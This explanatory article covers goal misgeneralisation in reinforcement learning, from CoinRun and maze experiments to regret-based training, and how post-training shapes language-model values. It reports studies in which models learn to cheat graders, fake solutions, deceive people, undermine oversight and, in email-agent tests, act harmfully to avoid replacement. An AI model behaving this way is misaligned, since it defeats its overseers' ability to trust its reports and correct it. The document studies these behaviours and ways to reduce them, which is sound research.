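Some changes to a reward function leave the best policy the same in every environment. For example, the delivery robot might get a small bonus whenever it moves closer to the desk and lose the same amount whenever it moves away. If the bonuses are discounted properly, they cancel out over any complete route, so the best route stays the same in every building. Other changes preserve the best policy only in the training environment. Skalse and colleagues note that the reward assigned to an impossible event doesn't affect behaviour. In a building without stairs, rewarding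 a fall downstairs therefore produces the same best policy as penalising it. Training there doesn't teach the robot how to use stairs, or determine what it will do when it encounters them.

Training reverses the observer's problem, because the designer knows the reward but not which goal the agent will acquire. In both cases, a new environment helps only if the competing goals would lead to different behaviour in it. A thousand more mazes with cheese in the corner would leave it just as unclear whether the mouse's goal is the cheese or the corner.

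### CoinRun as a test of goals

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the standard version of CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than they would have if it were invisible. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of the altered levels, though it may often have picked the coin up in passing.

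An agent can train on 100,000 levels, far more than it needs to learn the game, and still learn the wrong goal. The levels varied in their platforms and enemies, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and randomising it in more levels reduced the problem further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also went after coins everywhere else.

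Richer environments can make goal misgeneralisation possible. An agent that has only memorised a few levels fails at new ones because it can't play them. It has to learn to play well in general before it can competently pursue the wrong goal in a new level. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues note, Richard Ngo and others have warned that making agents' skills more robust without fixing their goals could therefore make outcomes worse.

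Finding out which proxy an agent has learned requires another environment. The CoinRun agents might have been running to the right or to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. However, the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall. Two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies, and the original levels would not have revealed this.

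### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned these examples into a general theory. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Training in such a level can never discourage the proxy. A level is *distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true reward. For the mouse, the kinds of level are:

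| Cheese | Corner | Distinguishing? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the corner | Reachable | No | Any shortest route to the corner leads to the cheese |
| Elsewhere, reachable | Reachable | Yes | The mouse can go to the corner and stay there |
| Elsewhere, reachable | Walled off | Yes | For the proxy goal, avoiding the cheese is as good as anything else |
| Walled off | Reachable or not | No | No policy can earn the true reward |

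The theory calls a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true reward by more than C, where rewards run from 0 to 1. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share after training, when people use the agent.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for a high average reward. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so suppose it finds one within ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy is perfect for the proxy goal and will fall short of the best true reward by more than βC after training.

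The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, ignoring it adds at most 0.01 to the average loss. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore leave a policy that still pursues the proxy. If the cheese is later always away from the corner and ignoring it loses more than 0.9 in every maze, the same policy will lose that much on average.

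The second theorem concerns training that minimises the agent's largest regret on any level. If this worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, the agent's average reward will be within ε of the best possible on any later mixture of levels, whatever α was.

This holds because a perfect policy would have no regret in any level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that has regret of at most ε in every level. A mouse that ignores cheese has a regret of nearly 1 in some mazes, which rules it out. If the process that chooses levels is imperfect but finds levels with regret within η of the highest, the bound on the agent's regret rises only to ε + η.

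Abdel Sadek and colleagues also showed that the requirement is no stricter than necessary, because any policy that stays within ε of the best reward on every possible mixture of levels must have a worst-case regret of at most ε. Training on the levels with the lowest reward, by contrast, doesn't work. When they tried this with the mouse, around 80% of the chosen mazes had unreachable cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes, and the mice didn't learn to play well in any kind of maze.

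### Experiments in three grid worlds

To find out how often ordinary training keeps the proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10% and then tested the mice almost entirely on distinguishing levels. Under ordinary domain randomisation, the mice needed roughly these shares to learn the true goal:

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
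| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In the world with keys and chests, a mouse uses one key to open each chest and earns reward only for opening chests. The ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so most of the keys are useless. In an earlier version of this game, Langosco and colleagues saw agents go out of their way to collect all the keys. Some agents also got distracted by the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they were carrying.

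Low scores on the distinguishing levels did not come from a lack of skill. The same mice did well on ordinary levels, and on the distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or accumulated keys.

In the corner world, the mice trained in about 1.5 million mazes, so a 1% share comes to about 15,000 mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Ordinary training still did not reliably teach the true goal, because these mazes were too small a share of the total. In the other 99%, going to the corner earned as much reward as going to the cheese, so the loss in the remaining 1% made up only a small part of the average.

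Longer training can only partly make up for rare levels. In the dish world, when these levels made up 0.1% of the training levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal as the researchers ran it beyond 200 million steps. At smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Those methods were ACCEL and a regret-based version of level replay. In the corner world, all of them taught the true goal when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, and some did so with an even smaller share. They trained the agent on these rare levels far more often than chance would have. The best combination used ACCEL with exact calculations of the highest possible reward. It was robust in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

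Designers usually can't calculate the highest possible reward, though. For keys and chests, it meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection in every level. Designers can instead use the highest reward the agent has ever earned in the level. But if the mouse rarely opens many of the chests in a level with few of them, that reward is below the highest possible, so the estimated regret is too low. In this world, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary randomisation.

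The methods also need some distinguishing levels. When the share of such levels was zero, replay had none to select, and ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. Maps of individual mice's performance show that even successfully trained mice handled some cheese positions badly, although they did well with the cheese elsewhere in the same maze.

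In CoinRun, 2% was enough, but Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between zero and 2%. The differences between these games show that no single percentage is safe, because the necessary share depends on the game, the length of training and how the agent sees the game.

### What designers have to build and reward

A major advantage of regret-based training is that designers don't need to know the proxy in advance. They don't have to guess that the mouse might be heading for the corner, because moving the cheese will reveal it. But this only works if the generator can move the cheese. If it can only build simulated offices with the mailroom at the end of the corridor, the delivery robot can have zero regret in every level while its goal remains ambiguous. For cases like this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other methods, such as having an agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar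 situations.

The reward must also be right in rare levels, because regret-based training amplifies its effect there, including the effect of any mistakes. These are the levels where designers are most likely to have overlooked something. Suppose a robot earns its reward when a sensor under the desk detects a parcel, but in a few offices the sensor is in the waste bin. A robot that puts parcels on desks has high regret in those offices, so regret-based training would select them and teach the robot to use the bin. Ordinary training might include too few of these offices to affect what the robot learns.

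The guarantee also requires that the agent can tell which level it is in. Suppose two offices look identical from the entrance, the parcel goes left in one and right in the other, and the robot gets only one try. No policy can have a better than 50% chance of success in both offices, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.5. Once the robot reaches that level of regret, minimising the worst case doesn't require it to get below 0.5 in any other office. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to their bound to account for this, and the guarantee is weak when that term is large. They think a refinement that goes on to minimise the remaining regret could solve the problem.

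The first theorem proves only that an approximately optimal policy with the wrong goal exists, not that training will find it. Policies with the right goal are also approximately optimal, so which one training finds depends on the learner.

### What the learner adds

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the true goal. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler image features, or because the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent feedback, as with collecting keys rather than opening chests. They compare this to evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

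The way observations are encoded can alone change which goal an agent learns. In the dish world, the mouse saw each maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used only one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Extra copies made ordinary training much more likely to teach the wrong goal. They added no information and left the mazes and rewards unchanged, but they made the dish more prominent in the network's input. The extra copies affected the regret-based methods much less.

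People can also misdescribe what an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They concluded that the agents detected the goal through one of the image's colour channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. An agent that relied on the green channel, for example, would detect a yellow gem but not a pure red line. Retraining with only the random seed changed could reverse the preference.

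Even so, learned goals have some regularities. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond, either one object or two in sequence. They then gave each agent 276 choices between pairs of objects, most of which it had never trained on. The choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining choices, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least.

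The agents' earlier training continued to affect their choices. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of the current goal object to a fixed level. In a simplified version, colour and shape are equally easy to learn, all values start at 0 and the fixed level is 10. Each training stage then adds

(10 − current value of the goal object) / 2

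to both the colour and the shape of that object:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond shape | Value of cross shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

An agent that has learned to value red starts the second stage already assigning the red cross half its value, so it needs to learn less about crosses. It also keeps its attraction to diamonds, because the second stage never penalises it. The real agents showed all of these effects. Two trained agents may both be good at finding red crosses but make different choices in a new maze, so knowing the final training environment isn't enough to predict an agent's goal.

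Training order mattered less overall than this example might suggest, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Brown and Young used one kind of network in one kind of maze, and a preference for shape may be specific to that kind of network. They also trained each agent with only one random seed, which is a concern given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. Any one agent's preferences might be an accident of its seed, but patterns that appear across 108 agents are unlikely to be.

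## How training environments shape the values of language models

The mouse that learned to run to a corner could not have learned to care whether another mouse was hungry, because its mazes contained no other mice. To care about others, an agent must have a concept of what they want or need, and that concept must affect what it does. An agent trained only in such mazes lacks the concept, however its designers set the reward.

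A language model learns from human text, before reinforcement learning begins, that people have their own wants and knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story that a pretrained Claude model completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. To continue such a story, a model has to keep track of what each person wants and what Linda doesn't know. But a pretrained model can also write a David who recommends Linda generously, so understanding people's motives doesn't determine how the model will act as an assistant.

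Researchers disagree about how training after pretraining shapes a language model's values. Some think it mainly selects among characters the model learned from text. If so, developers should ask what each training task implies about the character who does it. Others think that enough reward for results builds new motives, in which case developers should ask what all the rewarded behaviour has in common.

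### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues favour the selection view, though they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains. A pretrained model can continue text in the voice of a politician, a forum user or a fictional robot. Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, refines one character, the assistant. On this account, each training example is also evidence about what kind of character would reply that way.

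This would explain *emergent misalignment*, in which models trained to write code with security flaws in answer to ordinary requests also expressed hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. People who secretly put flaws in code are more likely than others to be malicious, so the examples made a malicious assistant more probable. But supplying flawed code is helpful if the user asks for it. When researchers added such requests to the training prompts, a method they call *inoculation prompting*, training on the same code no longer caused the wider hostility.

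Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that grew stronger in models with emergent misalignment. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotes from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. Artificially strengthening the pattern made misbehaviour more common, and suppressing it made misbehaviour less common, so in this case training seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned.

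In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training models to imitate example conversations changed their answers quickly. One set of conversations raised a 3-billion-parameter model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and this probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Another set hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

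Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers usually changed the models' opinions less. The two answers in a pair tended to express nearly the same values, so the pairs could not separate those values, just as a maze with cheese always in the corner cannot separate the goal of finding cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. When Bhatia and colleagues made pairs with contrasting values, training on them did change opinions. The earlier stability therefore came at least partly from the data. However, the study measured stated opinions, and a model may not act on the opinions it states.

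### Building motives from reward

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *shard theory* explains how reward could form values. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Similar thoughts then come more readily in similar situations, and the person gradually comes to value friendship.

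LessWrong's *Shard Theory* defines shards as computations that steer behaviour in particular contexts, in both brains and artificial networks. A shard that leads to reward becomes more likely to activate in similar situations. On this account, agents don't necessarily come to want reward itself. Reward strengthens whatever the agent was computing when it succeeded, so the agent's values depend on which situations it meets and how it tends to handle them. A network can have many shards that steer behaviour in different directions. Brown and Young's agents behaved somewhat like this, keeping some attraction to diamonds after they learned to seek crosses.

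Thousands of automatically graded tasks may differ in subject, tools and length, so a habit that works in only one of them earns little overall. But in every task, doing what the grader rewards scores as well as doing what the task's makers intended when the grader is right, and better when it is wrong. Adding environments can therefore remove narrow proxies, such as running to the right, without ever rewarding pursuit of the intended goal more than pursuit of the grader's approval. A model may still learn the intended goal, for example if guessing what the grader checks is harder than doing the work.

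Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, provide the best evidence that long training for results builds such a motive. They call a model *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure this, they changed the belief. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite one. A second copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

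grader gap = *r*₁ − *r*₂

where *r*₁ is how often the first copy used the style and *r*₂ how often the second did. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 points, and one that always followed the leadership would have a gap of −100. A model that kept to its own habits would have a gap of zero. The documents have to set two authorities against each other, because a model might otherwise adopt a style just because it had read a lot about it.

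Højmark and colleagues ran the test on OpenAI's o3 model at several stages of a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow from the early stages to the late ones. When they compared other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed small. As a check, they tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, and found an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

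The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish its task without that tool. Whether the late version of o3 kept the promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more than it did for the early version. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend, in which a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training went on.

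The o3 results come from one run before safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. They also don't rule out that training selected a character like the student who studies only for the exam, who is common in human text. The effect of inoculation prompting isn't evidence for selection over shard theory, because both can explain it. Under shard theory, if the user asks for flawed code, training strengthens the tendency to follow requests rather than the tendency to deceive.

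The two views differ more clearly on the effects of more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues accept that a large increase could produce goals unlike those of any character, since programs such as AlphaZero learned to pursue goals without any human text. They did not find that their account became a worse guide during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training, but they report this only as their impression.

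### How cheating can spread

If training on a task also teaches a model the character that the task implies, rewarding it for cheating at programming could affect much more than its programming. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in a November 2025 study. They gave models information about ways to cheat, through either instructions or invented documents, then trained them on programming tasks from Anthropic's production environments. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by deceiving people or undermining oversight. Preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable each countered this spread.

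Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic hasn't released its environments or Claude's weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced it at the UK AI Security Institute with four public models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and left three ways to cheat. In one version, the instructions described the cheats but told the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the cheats.

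All four models learned to cheat when the instructions described how. With documents alone, both Olmo models did, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the worst models, an Olmo with 7 billion parameters, misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, mostly because it got a colleague blamed 65% of the time in one of them. It averaged about 2.4% on the other five. A comparison model trained without a way to cheat also got slightly worse, so cheating may not explain all of the change.

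The invented documents also complicate the result, because in two of the four models they increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which the Anthropic study had not found. Perhaps they taught the models to associate cheating with bad character. In another attempt, models trained with reinforcement learning but without such documents cheated often but showed almost no wider misbehaviour. This fits the selection view, since the spread from cheating to wider misbehaviour seems to depend on what cheating implies about the assistant. But that attempt also used different environments, and one of its two models was not among the four.

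Golechha and colleagues also tried penalising models for moving too far from their original behaviour. Models trained with a strong penalty still cheated, but they showed less of the wider misbehaviour. Their written reasoning also described an honest solution more often, so a developer who read only the reasoning could miss the cheating.

Cheating can also enter training by accident. *Countdown-Code* is an environment that scores whether a model passes the tests separately from whether its mathematics is correct. According to the paper, models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the examples they imitated contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating and spread it beyond the original domain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar process, in which a shortcut that fools one grader develops into a general strategy of pursuing whatever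 graders reward.

Inoculation prompting takes little effort, but researchers at Anthropic found that its effect sometimes weakened with longer training and that it can be hard to predict which wording will work.

### Teaching the reasons behind good conduct

Developers can also teach a model why it should behave in a certain way. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models should behave and explains why, in the hope that Claude will understand the reasoning and ideally agree with it.

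Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that reasons can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They trained two copies of a language model to express the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After both stages, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

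The method also reduced serious misconduct in tests where a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by harmful means. Training on documents explaining the intended principles, then on example conversations, cut the misconduct rate from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, cut it only to 48% and 14%. With much more of this training, though, the second model did about as well without the documents.

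Li and colleagues compared five rules on their own with the same rules plus explanations, and with the same rules plus many detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify breaking it. In one model, this happened 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

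Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran similar tests on Claude Sonnet 4:

| Added training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in its replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |

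A set of only 3 million tokens did as well as the largest one, although it contained no dilemmas for the model itself. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical problem and the model gave advice. The most important step in making the set was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues think the misconduct came from a gap in the training environments. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so when the model had to act on its own, it defaulted to behaving like AIs in stories. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced one kind of misconduct from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about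 situations like the test. Adding varied instructions and unneeded tools to safety environments also produced a small but significant improvement.

The benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness, so this doesn't show whether the benefits would survive long training that rewards only results. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

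Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded good conduct directly. They wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and mixed a small number into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model given the same amount of training without them. When all the conversations were about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating in other areas. It was also harder to steer towards harmful behaviour with prompts.

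Reinforcement learning can therefore spread good conduct as well as bad, and either view can explain this. The result doesn't contradict the o3 findings, because the o3 run included no safety training. OpenAI's mixture is closer to what companies use, but the comparison shows only that the extra conversations helped, not whether the model still became more reward-seeking than it was before reinforcement learning.

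### Values from simulated societies

People acquire many of their values by living with others, so some researchers have proposed training AI agents in groups. Richard Ngo's *Shaping safer goals* collects several such ideas, which he calls speculative brainstorming. In one, two agents earn reward for the same result, but one is stronger and the other sees more of their surroundings, so the stronger agent does best by following the other's instructions. If this happens in enough different tasks, the stronger agent might learn obedience as a general habit. Ngo also suggests using competition to develop intelligence and then moving the agents to simpler, safer training.

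Jacob Cannell proposed raising agents in simulated societies that contain no evidence that they are simulated. Developers could watch how the agents treat each other and keep the designs that produce the most altruistic ones. The agents couldn't behave well just to impress the developers, because they wouldn't know the developers exist.

Living in a group would give agents plenty of experience with other agents' interests, so they could learn the concept that mazes don't teach. Whether they also acquire the motive depends on what group life rewards. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo expects it to reinforce gathering resources and building coalitions, because these are useful in almost any situation. He also expects goals reinforced for so long to be hard to remove later.

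Rewarding cooperation can leave it unclear which value an agent has learned. Suppose two delivery robots share a lift. A robot loses 1 point by giving way but gains 3 if the other robot later returns the favour, so giving way raises its expected score whenever the chance of this is above one in three. Among robots that meet regularly, one that cares about others and one that only expects favours in return will behave alike. With a stranger it will never meet again, only the robot that cares gives way, and it loses a point by doing so. Designers could reward giving way to strangers, but the value would then come from their grader rather than from the robots' society.

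Ngo and Cannell support these proposals with arguments, not experimental results. Humans are evidence that social animals can come to care about each other, but they also have long childhoods and close family ties, so group life alone may not be enough. Ngo worried that agents might learn to obey other artificial agents but not people. Pretraining also makes simulated societies less necessary, because language models already learn social concepts from text written by people who live in real societies.

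### What short, automatically graded tasks leave out

An automatic grader can reward only what it measures, and it usually stops measuring when the attempt ends. Training with such a grader probably fails to teach concern for delayed consequences, though this claim rests more on argument than on experiment. For example, a robot that props open a fire door delivers its parcel sooner and receives its reward before the danger arises. Similarly, when Xiaomi trained models only to pass tests, the models wrote code that was harder for people to maintain.

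A training environment can also fail to teach care for people who are absent. If an agent leaves a parcel where it blocks a wheelchair user an hour later, a simulation that ends at the delivery won't include the person or the problem. A language model could still take such a person into account because of its pretraining. If doing so doesn't lower the reward, training for results may leave the habit unchanged. But if checking the corridor takes extra time and the task has a deadline, training will tend to weaken the habit.

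Training can penalise a model for admitting failure. Suppose a model attempts an impossible task eight times, admitting failure seven times and once producing a fake solution that the grader accepts. Under GRPO, the fake gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each honest answer about −0.4, so training makes faking more likely. A grader that gave some credit for admitting failure would reduce this pressure, but it would also have to detect when a model gave up on a task it could have done.

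Moderation is also easy to leave out of training environments, because many tasks reward getting more of something and few penalise getting too much. Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) built eight test environments around neglected themes such as keeping a quantity within a healthy range, using resources sustainably and sharing them with other agents.

Developers can include some of these consequences in the score. For example, they could have a second agent maintain the first agent's code for a simulated year, and reward the first according to how easy the work was. This would take much more computing power per attempt, and it would cover only the consequences that someone had thought to simulate.
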